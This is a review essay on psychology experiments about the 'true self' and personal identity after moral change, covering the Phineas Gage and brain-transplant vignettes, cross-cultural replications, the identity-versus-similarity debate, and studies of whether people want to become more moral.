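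These four experiments also do not show which judgment causes the other, because people might first decide that Maria is unhappy and then infer what she is like deep down. In a fifth experiment, Newman and colleagues therefore told half of 570 participants that John was fundamentally good at his core and the other half that he was fundamentally evil, then asked the earlier questions about him. Overall, participants who read that he was evil were more willing to say that he valued discrimination, that he was happy in a bad life, that he was weak-willed when he failed to do wrong and that he deserved blame. The effect sizes (d) were 0.53 for happiness, 0.35 for blame, 0.16 for weakness of will and 0.10 for valuing. With about 70 people in each group, the last two effects are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

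Describing someone as evil made people more willing to call him happy. This also counts against a simpler explanation, that people refuse to call a bad woman happy because the word would sound like approval. If that were the reason, they should have been even less willing to call an evil person happy.

The experiment on valuing matters most for the question of an improved self, because the first Jim hasn't changed at all. He has an impulse that he regrets, and people are fairly willing to count it as one of his values because they think well of it. If an idealised Jim came to endorse racial equality, people could say that he had valued it all along. The real Jim would disagree, and the experiment doesn't show that he would be wrong.

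### Misanthropes and people in other countries

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether only cheerful people, or only Americans, believe in a good true self. They first gave 280 Americans a questionnaire about trust in other people, with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people." Each participant read about either six improvements or six declines in characters' behaviour. Some predicted whether the characters would go back to their old ways, and others rated how far the new behaviour was true to the characters' deepest selves.

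Misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that a reformed character would relapse into bad behaviour. But like other participants, they saw improvements as closer to the character's true self than declines. Among the 39 most misanthropic people who answered the true-self question, improvements averaged 5.92 on the nine-point scale and declines averaged 4.10.

Some participants may only have been reacting to the flattering phrase "true self", so De Freitas and colleagues ran a second study without it, using the stories of the assassin and the robber. The most misanthropic participants still rated giving in to the bad motive nearly four points out of seven higher for weakness of will than giving in to the good one. This test is less direct than it looks because true-self ratings explained so little of the answers to those stories in the earlier experiment. The first study is better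 evidence, but only about half of its participants answered the true-self question, so it could have missed a modest influence of misanthropy.

To compare countries, the researchers used the twelve stories from the first study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe, with local names for the characters. They chose Colombia, Singapore and Russia because people there tend to describe themselves more through their relationships and less through private traits than Americans do. To check this, they had everyone complete twenty sentences beginning "I am", and all three groups mentioned their relationships more than the Americans did.

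| Country | Participants after exclusions | Improvements credited to the true self, out of 4 | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 119 | 2.51 | .38 |
| Russia | 126 | 2.15 | .29 |
| Singapore | 102 | 1.77 | .27 |
| Colombia | 204 | 1.68 | .29 |

In every country, people credited the true self with improvements more than with declines, and the size of that gap did not differ reliably between countries. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise this consistency. But Americans credited the true self with 63% of improvements, Singaporeans with 44% and Colombians with 42%. So people in Singapore and Colombia usually attributed improvements to something else, such as what the person had learned from others.

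The participants outside the United States all came from universities, and the researchers excluded 68 of the 170 Singaporeans for failing an attention check. De Freitas and colleagues say the work should extend to small-scale societies such as hunter-gatherers. Their results are good evidence that the preference for improvements isn't limited to Americans, but they can't establish that it is universal.

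### Why people might believe in a good true self

People may believe that the true self is good because thinking well of others makes them easier to trust and thinking well of oneself is comfortable. Commentators have suggested explanations of this kind, including concern for reputation and people's common tendency to think themselves better than others. Strohminger, in *'True self' Journal Club*, replies that people also see others' true selves as good, which self-flattery can't explain. Lee and Feldman's direct ratings suggest that Strohminger and the commentators are both partly right, since participants rated the average true self as good and their own as better still. The misanthropes' belief is harder to explain this way, because they show little sign of wanting to think well of anyone.

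De Freitas and colleagues prefer to explain belief in a true self by psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. This tendency appears early in childhood and takes similar forms in many cultures. If the true self is the hidden nature that people attribute to a person, that would explain why belief in it varies so little with culture or outlook. Earlier research found that the more people think a trait belongs to the true self, the more they regard it as inborn and unchangeable.

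Essentialism alone doesn't explain why the hidden nature should be good. People often attribute bad essences to whole groups, such as immigrants from a particular region, even though they tend to attribute good ones to the individual members. The best evidence that people link essence with goodness comes from studies of things other than people. In one experiment, participants read about a nation with morally good laws in some regions and morally bad laws in others, and they tended to say that the good laws reflected the nation's true essence. Other studies found the same tendency with scientific papers, rock bands and universities. People have little need to believe that scientific papers are good deep down, so these results count against explanations based on comfort or trust. De Freitas and colleagues suggest, as a possibility for future research, that people may think of an essence as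 a purpose, and of being moral as the purpose of a human being. None of their experiments tests this idea.

Lee and Feldman examined a social explanation, that people see the true self in whatever society approves of. Participants rated how well the change in each story fitted social norms. Those who saw a closer fit also tended to see more of the true self in the change, but the correlations were weak, mostly between .07 and .21 for the clearly good changes and between .10 and .30 for the political ones. Even a correlation of .30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, their overall choices were not reliably related to their ratings of norms. The political results also fit this explanation poorly, because liberals and conservatives live in the same society and still see different values in the same person's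 true self.

People's own values seem to predict their answers better than society's expectations do, and those values include more than morality. *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports four preregistered studies with 2,911 participants, who didn't always think a life of moral excellence would bring them closest to their true selves. They preferred a balance of pursuits, including aesthetic ones, and many people may feel that morality constrains them as much as it expresses who they are. Someone who would like to be kinder might therefore recognise himself in a kinder version who still plays the piano, but not in a saint who has given it up.

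## What people mean by "not the same person"

When participants say that the cruel Phineas is not the same person, they may mean that one man has gone and another has taken his place, or just that Phineas has become very different. If they mean only that he is very different, their answers don't show whether people would regard a better version of you as someone else, since everyone already agrees that a better version would be different.

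### The objection and the first replies

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that many of the experiments fail to separate identity from similarity, and so don't support some of the conclusions that researchers have drawn about common sense. Their example is Bob, who is kind and generous at 20 and later turns into a psychopath who robs stores and kicks dogs. Bob is now very different from his younger self, but people still consider him the same individual, who can keep his passport and still owes his taxes.

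The philosopher Joshua Knobe makes the same point about Phineas in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*. If the man went to a bank after the accident to withdraw money from Phineas's account, it would be absurd for the clerk to refuse because he isn't Phineas. Knobe somewhat overstates the puzzle by putting the average answer about the cruel Phineas near the middle of Tobia's scale, since it was on the "same person" side. But in Strohminger and Nichols's transplant experiment, people who read that Jim had lost his conscience tended to deny that he was still Jim, and presumably they too would have let him use his own bank account.

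De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied by reversing Bob's story. If Bob starts as a man who kicks dogs and becomes the nicest of people, he changes just as much as in the original story. Yet people say he is still the same person, so they can't be judging by the amount of change alone. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which belief in a morally good essence statistically accounted for the difference between improvement and decline, while ratings of similarity didn't.

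They also think people mean what they say. When Gage's family said he was "no longer Gage," they felt that the man they had loved was gone, and relatives of people with severe brain disease can feel that only a shell is left. On this view, passports and taxes follow legal identity, which depends on superficial things such as having the same body and date of birth. Even someone with Capgras delusion, who believes an impostor has replaced a relative, might admit that the "person" is still there in this superficial sense. They conclude of moral goodness, "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person."

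Starmans and Bloom replied with a second letter, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* They think the answer is plainly no. They accept that people see a smaller change when someone improves, and even that this is because people think the goodness was already there. (Bloom is a co-author of the first paper on the good true self.) But they say this shows only which of Bob's traits people consider most important. Someone can think kindness is the most important thing about Bob without thinking he would cease to exist if he lost it.

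They argue that legal identity rests partly on ordinary beliefs about who is who. If Bob died and surgeons put Fred's brain into his body, we would give the person who now looks like Bob a new name and new papers, which we never do for a man who has merely become wicked. They also compare "no longer Gage" with "I'm just not myself today," which can't be literally true.

Starmans and Bloom make the stronger case in this exchange about whether the wicked Bob still exists. De Freitas and colleagues' strongest point is that people judge improvement and decline differently, but this counts only against a simple kind of similarity that is the same in both directions. They also overstate how uniform the finding is, since Earp and colleagues' participants often rated an improved man as a very different person. Still, a letter can't establish what participants meant, and several teams have since tried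 to find out by asking questions that avoid the words "same person."

### Counting the people in the story

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022), in *One—But Not the Same*, used a method that came partly from teaching. Students struggle to say whether someone is "numerically" the same person, but they use names and pronouns easily. If someone says of Reid's general that *he* was flogged as a boy, they have treated the boy and the general as one individual, even if they wouldn't call them "the same person."

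The researchers gave 301 people Tobia's story about Phineas, adding that he grew up in Brooklyn, and then the disagreement between Art and Bart. Participants said whom they agreed with, then how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. They also rated two statements about the man after the accident, one that he was born in Brooklyn and the other that he was originally kind (or cruel) and had become the opposite. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who counted three or more people, which left 268 participants.

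| Question | Phineas improves | Phineas gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Art or Bart (1 = Art, 7 = Bart) | 2.65 | 3.32 |
| Counted one person | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Brooklyn is his birthplace (1 = strongly agree) | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| He used to have the opposite character (1 = strongly agree) | 1.58 | 1.64 |

Tobia's finding replicated almost exactly (d = 0.39, compared with his 0.36). (A footnote in the paper prints Tobia's two averages the wrong way round.) But the direction of change made no detectable difference to the other three answers. The spread of ratings also shows that more than 8% of those who read about a decline must have leaned towards Bart, the character who says that Phineas no longer exists. So some people sided with Bart and then counted one person in the story. For them, at least, Tobia's wording didn't restrict the question to numerical identity.

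When asked how many people a story describes, people might just count living bodies. The statement about Phineas's former character helps with this problem because it explicitly says that the man who is now cruel is the one who used to be kind, but that wording also makes the one-person reading rather easy to accept. The birthplace question has a smaller flaw, which Schwenkler and colleagues noticed only afterwards. The story says where Phineas grew up, not where he was born. That probably explains the weaker agreement with it, but not why agreement was the same after improvement and decline.

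Schwenkler and colleagues' second experiment reused Jim's brain transplant. Strohminger and Nichols had written that the patient "lost" his conscience or memories, which suggests that he is the man who used to have them. Schwenkler and colleagues wrote instead that the patient has no conscience, or no memories. Among the 171 participants left after exclusions, average disagreement with the claim that he is still Jim was 1.93 when nothing had changed, 2.73 without memories and 3.22 without a conscience. The gap between memories and conscience was about half the size of the gap in the original study and could have been due to chance.

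Again, nearly everyone counted one person: 90.9% when Jim had no memories, 93.2% when he had no conscience, and 86.0% when he was psychologically unchanged. The differences between these percentages could easily be due to chance. But about one reader in seven counted two people even when nothing about Jim's mind had changed, so the few who counted two after a moral change may not have been reacting to his morals.

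### Asking in Lithuanian, and with objects

In English, "the same" can mean either the very same individual or the same in kind. Lithuanian speakers can distinguish these meanings by contrasting *tas pats*, for the first, with *toks pats*, for the second. Berniūnas and Dranseika used these phrases in *Folk concepts of person and identity* (2016) to question earlier findings about memory. When the wording made clear that the question was about the individual, Lithuanians were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person.

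Dranseika later applied the idea to moral change with Nichols and Strohminger, who had run the original experiments on the moral self. According to INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, a notice from an ethics centre in Kraków, they found that when people say a morally altered person is dramatically different, they mean that he is "qualitatively transformed, but numerically intact." This result is hard to dismiss as a verdict from critics of the field, since Nichols and Strohminger produced the finding that the critics attacked.

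Another set of four experiments, with 2,446 participants, provides a check on whether people in these tests might say "one person" whatever happened to Phineas or Jim. The researchers used simple cases about objects to show participants the two meanings of "same," then asked which applied to a person who had changed. For the moral changes in the earlier literature, the answers fitted the similarity meaning. But when someone's whole brain or soul had been replaced with another person's, most participants said that the result was a different individual. A substantial minority disagreed, perhaps because the body was the same. So most people will say that one person has replaced another when the story gives them a good enough reason, but a change of character doesn't seem to be enough.

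### Duties towards a changed partner

*The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) is the best attempt to defend the older findings, and it looks at what people would do. We owe our mothers things we don't owe strangers, and a mother's new hair colour or job doesn't change that, because she is still the same person. The researchers argue that if people who say someone is "not the same" after losing his morals are thinking about identity, they should feel that they owe him less, but if they are thinking only about similarity, their duties should stay as they were.

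In the first study, 290 Americans each thought of someone close to them, called the partner. In the story, a mad scientist kidnaps the partner and a stranger and swaps their brains. Depending on the version, the two patients then keep their minds intact, lose all their memories, or lose their consciences. Participants said which patient was their partner. They then learned that there was only enough medicine to save one patient, and said which should live.

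| First study | No mental change | Memories lost | Conscience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is the patient with the partner's brain | 76% | 63% | 51% |
| Neither patient is the partner | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| Would save neither patient | 7% | 5% | 23% |

People also thought it less wrong to sacrifice the patient with the partner's brain if he had lost his conscience than if his mind was unchanged. The corresponding difference between lost conscience and lost memories wasn't statistically significant.

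Everett and colleagues take the results as evidence that people think partly about identity. But letting both patients die makes more sense as a reaction to what the patients have become. If you believed that your husband was gone and a stranger had his brain, that stranger would still die without the medicine. The story describes the patients as no longer caring about anyone they used to love and as unmoved when the scientist threatens to torture those people. A participant could be sure that the patient is her husband and still think he is dangerous, or simply not want to save him.

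The second study replaced the medicine with a decision about whether to take one of the patients home and care for him until he died. The basic finding about identity did not recur. Among 288 participants, 26% said that neither patient was the partner when nothing mental had changed, 31% when the patients had lost their memories and 33% when they had lost their consciences, differences small enough to be due to chance. The ratings of identity didn't differ reliably either. But people felt less of a duty to care for the patient with the partner's brain after he had lost his memories or his conscience, and the two losses reduced it about equally. Felt duties therefore fell without a measurable fall in judgments of identity, which counts against using duties as a sign of identity.

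Duties and concern can apparently weaken with dissimilarity alone, which is also a problem for the prediction that duties won't change if people are judging similarity. Knobe describes a study by Mott in which people were less inclined to punish someone who had changed a great deal since a crime, and he thinks they were simply responding to how different the offender had become. In other experiments, people cared less about their own future welfare when they expected to change a lot.

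Everett and colleagues also mention time limits on prosecution, but they conclude that similarity and identity may not be fully separable. In Parfit's theory, what matters is how strongly a person's mental life is connected over time, and the things that connect it also make the earlier and later person alike. This is a serious point about what we should care about, but it doesn't help explain what participants mean, because someone can think an old offender deserves less punishment without thinking there have been two people. Both studies also deal only with loss, so they don't show whether a wife would feel she owed less to a husband who had become kinder.

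### What someone is really about

If nearly everyone agrees that the changed man is Phineas, why do many of them also agree that he isn't? Knobe's answer is that they are using what psychologists call a dual character concept, which has two standards for applying it. His first example is a physics professor who runs experiments and writes papers but clings to her theory and ignores the evidence against it. People tend to agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but also that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, she isn't one. They accept both statements even when the two appear in a single sentence.

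Only some concepts, such as "scientist," "friend" and "poem," have one standard for membership and another for living up to what such things are really about, which Knobe calls their characteristic values. It makes sense to say that a woman is clearly a friend in one sense but ultimately not a friend at all, and the same goes for a poem, but not for a second cousin or a table of contents.

This second standard is different from similarity. A new hip-hop song might sound unlike any earlier one and still express what hip-hop is about, while another might closely copy the old songs and fail to express it. More importantly, no changed version of science can resemble present-day science more than present-day science resembles itself. But present-day science doesn't fully live up to its own values, and an improved version might do so better.

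Saying that something "isn't really" what it is can be a way of criticizing it for failing at being that thing. Saying that a band isn't really punk rock is an insult only if it is a punk band, and the same remark about Bach's partitas wouldn't be an insult. On this account, "he isn't really Phineas" makes sense as a complaint only if he is Phineas. Similarly, an old friend of Parfit's Russian nobleman might say that "it isn't even really him anymore" after finding him interested only in his own privileges. She finds this sad because she doesn't doubt that he is the man she knew.

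Knobe then treats an individual as having characteristic values too, which can differ from how he behaves. If Phineas was kind before the accident, people tend to assume that his characteristic values were kind as well, and the cruel man he becomes fails to live up to them. If he was cruel, people disagree about his values, since many believe that even a cruel man is good deep down. Those who think his values were cruel should say that the kind man he becomes isn't truly Phineas, while those who think he was good deep down should say that the kind man is more truly Phineas than he was before the accident.

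This would explain how readers can see the reformed Scrooge as both unlike the miser and closer to who he really was. Similarly, an improved version of you could differ from you as you are now but be closer to who you really are.

Knobe tested the account by giving 205 people one of Tobia's two stories. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the man is clearly still Phineas in one sense but, if you think about what it really means to be Phineas, not truly Phineas at all. The average was 5.5 when Phineas had become cruel and 4.6 when he had become kind, a difference of about d = 0.5. Most people who read about the decline agreed with the statement, whereas Tobia's participants had tended not to side with Bart, so the statement probably comes closer than Bart's view to what people think about the cruel Phineas. Disagreement is hard to interpret, though, because the statement has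 two parts. Someone might disagree because they think the kind man is truly Phineas, or because they think he isn't Phineas in any sense.

### Similarity and characteristic values compared

If people judge only by similarity, an improved Phineas should seem about as changed as one who got worse by the same amount, and he can never seem more like Phineas than the original did. Knobe's account predicts less resistance to calling the improved man truly Phineas, and a lot of disagreement about it. Both accounts predict that people will count one man throughout, so the counting and Lithuanian results don't help us choose between them. Schwenkler and colleagues say this about their own findings. The Lithuanian phrases distinguish the same individual from the same kind of person, so a participant who had Knobe's second standard in mind would have had no obvious way to express it.

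The direction-of-change effect favours Knobe's view, although some studies found little or no difference between improvement and decline. Studies of things other than people also favour his view. In one that he describes, participants were more inclined to say that a physics paper called "Atom Dynamics" was no longer really that paper if a revision had removed its good parts than if it had removed its bad ones. *Normative Judgments and Individual Essence* (2016), which reports these experiments, also covers a study in which the researchers changed what participants believed about a thing's essence. Believing that the essence was good caused participants to judge improvement and decline differently, which similarity alone does not explain.

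Starmans and Bloom adapt the similarity account by counting hidden goodness among the traits a person already has. On this version, the improved man has changed less than he seems to have. This explains the direction of the effect, but it comes close to Knobe's view, because the improved man is no longer being compared with what Phineas was actually like.

Similarity explains other results more easily. Earp and colleagues' participants gave high scores for change even when Jim became a good man, and participants in Strohminger and Nichols's pill experiment thought losing a vice changed a person about as much as losing a virtue. Knobe's own results raise a similar difficulty. The average for the improved Phineas was 4.6, above the midpoint, so participants leaned slightly towards saying that he was *not* truly Phineas. Knobe would attribute this to people who think cruelty was what Phineas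 was about. But on his account, those people should also feel that something has gone wrong when a cruel man turns kind, because he is failing to live up to his cruelty. Perhaps a few do, while being glad of the change on the whole. It seems more likely that many of them said he was not truly Phineas because he had changed so much.

The two accounts probably each describe some of the answers. Asking how much Jim has changed encourages people to judge similarity, while asking whether he is truly or ultimately Phineas encourages them to think about what he stood for. A better test of Knobe's explanation would ask participants what the cruel Phineas really stood for, and then whether the kind man is more truly Phineas than he was before. Knobe asked neither question in his experiment. If his explanation is right, the people who answer yes to the second question should be those who saw something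 good in the cruel man. If people judge only by similarity, nobody should answer yes.

For the question of moral improvement, this dispute matters less than what the two accounts agree on, which is that nearly everyone took Phineas to be the same individual whether he became better or worse. So only Knobe's second standard could give a reason to prefer the better man's wishes, and that standard depends on a judgment about what the person stands for.

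Knobe suggests, only as a hypothesis, that people sense something wrong when a thing falls short of its own values. He adds that other reasons can outweigh this, and that changing the thing to fit the values isn't always the best remedy. For example, a philosophy paper that fails as philosophy might do better as a mathematics paper. So a banker who believed the miser was failing to be Scrooge could criticize him for it, but would still need some other reason to give the money away.

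## What people say about their own moral improvement

Phineas and Jim are strangers to the people who judge them, whereas someone judging a future version of himself knows how he expects and wants to change, and has a stake in the answer. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) ran five online studies in which people judged changes to their own traits. These studies are probably the most direct evidence on whether people would see a better version of themselves as the same person.

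### Changes in one's own traits

In the first study, 292 people considered 40 of their own characteristics. Seven were moral, such as honesty, selflessness and values, and the rest concerned personality, preferences, experiences and memories. One group imagined each characteristic improving, another imagined it getting worse, and a third imagined only that it would change. Participants rated each change on a slider from 0 (I will "really be myself") to 100 (I will "not at all be myself").

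Across the whole list, improvement averaged 27.0, decline 50.4 and unspecified change 43.9. In the group that imagined unspecified change, moral characteristics scored 63.1, well above personality (48.4), preferences (37.1), experiences (31.1) and memories (26.2). So people rank morality first when judging themselves, as they do when judging strangers. But improvement scored fairly low in all five categories, and the gap between improvement and decline was widest for morality and personality.

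The 23-point gap is far larger than the one Earp and colleagues found for Jim, which was at most eight or nine points. Part of the reason may be that "really be myself" sounds like a question about the true self, which people tend to think improvements bring out. Molouki and Bartels pretested four questions, including whether one would be "fundamentally the same person," and kept the one whose answers agreed best with answers to the others. They say they are measuring continuity, which comes in degrees, and deliberately avoid calling it identity. According to a review by Everett and colleagues, Prinz and Nichols, who had found no effect of the direction of change for other people, also found none when they asked people about themselves.

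The instructions also let participants decide what counted as an improvement. Someone told to imagine that his values have improved will picture more of what he already admires, such as being more patient with his children. If he eats meat with a clear conscience, he won't picture himself giving it up. The low scores therefore suggest that people would recognise themselves in someone who better lived up to their present ideals, but provide little evidence about whether they would recognise themselves in someone whose ideals had changed.

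The scores for unspecified change help explain why people feel less connected to their future selves when researchers tell them that their core characteristics may change, even though they generally expect to improve over their lives. Molouki and Bartels suggest that people don't think of improvement when they hear the word "change." If so, people might recognize themselves in a future self described as having better values but not in the same self described as having different values.

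### Expected and wanted changes

In the second study, 299 people picked the characteristics they most expected to improve, to stay the same and to get worse. They then imagined their top choice from each group improving, staying the same and getting worse. The averages below use the same scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants imagined | Trait they expected to improve | Trait they expected to stay the same | Trait they expected to get worse |
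|---|---|---|---|
| It improves | 18.8 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| It stays the same | 34.2 | 18.5 | 33.3 |
| It gets worse | 69.1 | 72.3 | 39.5 |

When people expected a trait to improve, they thought they would be less themselves if it stayed the same than if it improved. Similarity doesn't easily explain this, because a person who stays the same is by definition more like their present self. Molouki and Bartels give the example of a new university student who regards intellectual growth as part of who she is. After four years, she might feel less herself if she hadn't grown intellectually than if she had, even though she would have changed less.

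The last column is hard to explain if people simply see themselves as good deep down. When people expected a trait to get worse, they saw its decline as no more of a break in who they are than its improvement. Molouki and Bartels conclude that people compare a change with the path they expect their lives to take, which is usually but not always one of improvement. They compare this with how we keep track of objects. An iceberg that has shrunk since last month can be the same iceberg, but one that has grown can't, whereas a child can have grown but not shrunk.

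However, the traits that people expected to get worse were often memories, which matter less to them. Participants expected 15% of the moral traits they picked to get worse, compared with 76% of the memories. In the fourth study, with 399 people, expectations still made a clear difference after the researchers allowed for the kind of trait and how good participants thought theirs already was. The results can't show whether people who expect to become morally worse would feel as much like themselves if they did.

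In the third study, 310 people answered questions about their wishes instead of their expectations. For traits they wanted to improve, the average was 14.7 if the trait improved and 32.8 if it stayed the same. For traits they wanted to keep as they were, the average was still only 18.0 if the trait improved, compared with 14.0 if it stayed the same. So people saw the improved person as themselves almost as much when they hadn't wanted the improvement. The same was true of observers in Earp and colleagues' experiment on wanted changes.

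Molouki and Bartels write that people "do not treat improvement as much of a change at all." The results roughly support this, although the studies differ on whether improvement counts as any change. On a scale where higher scores mean more of a break, improvement scored almost the same as staying the same in the second study (29.1 and 28.6), lower in the third (16.4 and 23.4), and slightly higher in the fourth (25.9 and 20.6).

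Participants might have been thinking of the person they would like to be rather than the person they expected to become. To check, Molouki and Bartels asked half of the people in the fourth study how close each outcome would bring them to their ideal. If a trait stayed the same, the average distance was 20.6 from being oneself and 36.6 from one's ideal. Answers for the two selves also differed in the fifth study, which had 361 participants and used questions about wishes. People evidently distinguish the self they expect to have from the one they would choose, even if the two have a good deal in common.

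### Oneself, a friend and a foe

Everett, Skorburg and colleagues (2022), in *For Who Do Moral Changes Matter?*, varied who was changing as well as how. Across five studies, participants considered changes in morality, warmth, competence, memories and preferences, and the person who changed was the participant, a friend, a stranger or a "foe." Moral changes disrupted identity most for all four. (The earlier review had described the foe as an exception.)

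But a friend seemed most different after becoming less moral, while a foe seemed more different after becoming more moral. This is hard to explain if the direction-of-change effect comes from a belief that everybody is good deep down, since even misanthropes showed that belief when they judged strangers. Expectations explain it more easily, because few people expect an enemy to become kind.

Most people presumably think of themselves more as a friend than as a foe, which fits the low scores for improvement in Molouki and Bartels's studies. People who despise themselves might answer differently, and they may have the most reason to hope for a change. It is also unclear whether people are more lenient with themselves than with those they like. Everett and colleagues note in their review that they had not directly compared answers about oneself with answers about a friend.

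### Looking back on one's own wrongs

People have not lived through imagined improvements, but they can look back at something they did wrong and say whether they are still the person who did it. In *Remembering moral and immoral actions in constructing the self* (Stanley, Henne and De Brigard, 2018), 90 people each recalled three right and three wrong actions of their own from the past ten years. They felt more like a different person since the wrong actions than since the right ones, by 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. Most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long ago each action happened, in case the wrong ones were older.

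A second study, with 99 people, used more closely matched memories, such as one occasion when participants had helped someone and one when they had harmed someone. Agreement with "I am the same person now" averaged 5.91 for helping and 3.55 for harming. The averages were 5.16 for honesty and 3.93 for dishonesty, and results were similar for fairness and loyalty. For all four kinds of wrong, the average was slightly below 4, the middle of the scale, so people leaned towards saying that they were no longer the same.

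The third study asked some of its 238 participants about other people's actions. Whether the action was right or wrong made no detectable difference to their judgments. If remembering a bad deed simply made people think of moral change, it should have affected their judgments of others too. Stanley and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to distance themselves from their own wrongs. This is one of the few findings in this field that clearly show people treating themselves differently from others, and it comes from real memories rather than invented stories.

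In the fourth study, 804 people each recalled one action and said whether they now had more of the relevant virtue. Those who remembered being unfair thought they had become fairer by a larger amount (5.11) than those who remembered being fair (4.33). The differences for honesty, helpfulness and loyalty were between 0.5 and 0.6 points, and the one for helpfulness was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for the date of the action. Even people who remembered good deeds scored above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to think they had improved whichever kind of action they recalled. The researchers did not check whether they had.

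*I'm Not the Person I Used to Be* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, examined how people judge the deeds themselves. In one experiment, 48 young adults spent half an hour recalling lies they had told and another half hour recalling lies others had told them. They judged their own lies less harshly. Across the experiments, people also judged their older wrongs more severely than their recent ones, and judged their actions more severely if they felt they had been very different people at the time. People may condemn an old lie because they have changed, or they may feel they have changed because that makes the lie easier to condemn, and the correlation fits either explanation.

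People who report moral improvement may disown their earlier selves, but only to a limited extent. One participant in the 2017 study described telling a boyfriend that contact with a former partner had stopped, while keeping a secret email account to write to that partner. The participant used the first person throughout, so by Schwenkler and colleagues' reasoning about pronouns, the participant and the liar are one individual. Similarly, someone who says "I was a different person then" while apologizing still thinks he owes the apology. Stanley and colleagues say that their results concern similarity and that numerical identity stays fixed. They also accept that participants who called themselves different people may have been expressing disapproval of the deed.

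This contrasts with Molouki and Bartels. People expect to remain themselves if they improve, but those who look back on a wrong they did, and think they have improved since, feel rather unlike the person who did it. The questions differ too much for the numbers to be comparable, but people might well be more likely to see themselves as the same person before an improvement than after it.

### Whether people want to be more moral

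People may recognise a morally better self as themselves without wanting to become it. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well how they would like the participants to change. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for how much of each trait the participants already had.

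Moral improvement ranked low among the participants' goals. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, reports that in one of the two samples, 48% put becoming less anxious among their top three goals and 44% put becoming less depressed. Only 9% chose becoming more compassionate, and 3% chose becoming more moral in general. The participants' friends and relatives chose much the same goals for them but wanted less change overall. They seemed to care more about whether a change would make the participant happier than whether it would make the participant a better person.

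People who lacked a trait usually wanted more of it, but Sun and Goodwin found that this connection was weaker for moral traits. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, cite a study in which people low in honesty and humility were no keener than others to gain them. If that holds generally, the people whom moral improvement would change most are not especially likely to want it.

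Gander and Wagner's own results are more encouraging. They asked 2,792 German speakers and 6,787 English speakers about 24 "character strengths," a standard list of good traits that includes kindness and creativity. On average, people wanted more of all 24. A strength's connection with well-being predicted how much people wanted it, but its moral value did not. This supports Sun and Goodwin only in part, since they found that moral traits attract less interest. The lists may explain the disagreement. Many of Sun and Goodwin's participants put freedom from anxiety and depression first, but that isn't a character strength, so Gander and Wagner's list had fewer popular alternatives to kindness. The German speakers had also signed up for a programme to increase their well-being, so they already wanted to change something. For about a third of them, the goals they named decided which training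 they would get, which gave them a practical reason to answer carefully.

Another study, *Moral Migration*, asked specifically about empathy and found that most people did want more of it, especially the ability to see things from another person's point of view. So people would accept moral improvement if someone offered it, but they would rather have something else first.

### Which improvements people want, and why

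Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023), in *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, asked 1,818 people to describe, in their own words, one change that would make them more moral, because rating a list of traits may not show what people have in mind when they think of becoming better. About half were visitors to a website for research on moral psychology, and the rest were paid online participants. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *New study provides insights on people’s motivations to be moral*, the most common goals, in order, were to become more compassionate, less reactive and more honest. Wanting to do more good was more common than wanting to do less harm.

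Some of the changes people wanted were modest. WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, a university article about the research, reports that one person wanted to "practice more kindness toward others in daily life." This goal is to do more of something the person already values, and the improvements that Molouki and Bartels's participants imagined were probably similar. Finding out that one's moral views were mistaken was not among the common goals, though some people mentioned becoming more open-minded.

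The best predictor of how strongly people wanted to become more moral was how much they thought the change would benefit themselves. Nearly half said they were motivated most by their own sake, and 16% by their immediate family's. Smaller numbers were thinking mainly of friends, acquaintances or people in general. People also had a stronger desire for changes they thought were within their control. Kara-Yakoubian notes, however, that the study asked about a change people would like to make, not one they were already working on.

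People might still give moral improvement low priority because they fear losing themselves. Someone might leave his morals alone for the same reason that he would refuse a brain transplant. *What's In It for Me?* (Berman and Sun, 2025) reports four preregistered studies, with samples of 110 to 303 people in Britain, that tested this idea against several others. Participants imagined that one of their traits had changed enough to make a noticeable difference in daily life, and judged what else would change with it. A trait is causally central if changing it would change many others. People protecting their identities should have avoided improving central traits, while people who hoped that one improvement would lead to others, as when less anxiety makes someone more sociable, should have preferred to improve those traits.

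The results ruled out both explanations, as well as the idea that people find moral traits harder to change. They supported two other explanations. People thought they were already highly moral, and they expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and their goals. Berman and Sun found that people did expect to benefit from becoming more moral, but less than from becoming more efficient or less anxious, for example. The first experiment had defined morality partly as self-sacrifice, which could have made it sound against a person's own interests, so the researchers removed self-sacrifice from the definition in the next experiment.

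This is fairly good, though indirect, evidence that fear for one's identity isn't what holds people back. Molouki and Bartels cite research in which changes to causally central traits seemed more disruptive to the self, so causal centrality is a relevant measure. But a trait could also be central to someone for other reasons, such as being proud of it. The answer might be different for drugs, since people are reluctant to take ones that alter traits they see as central to themselves.

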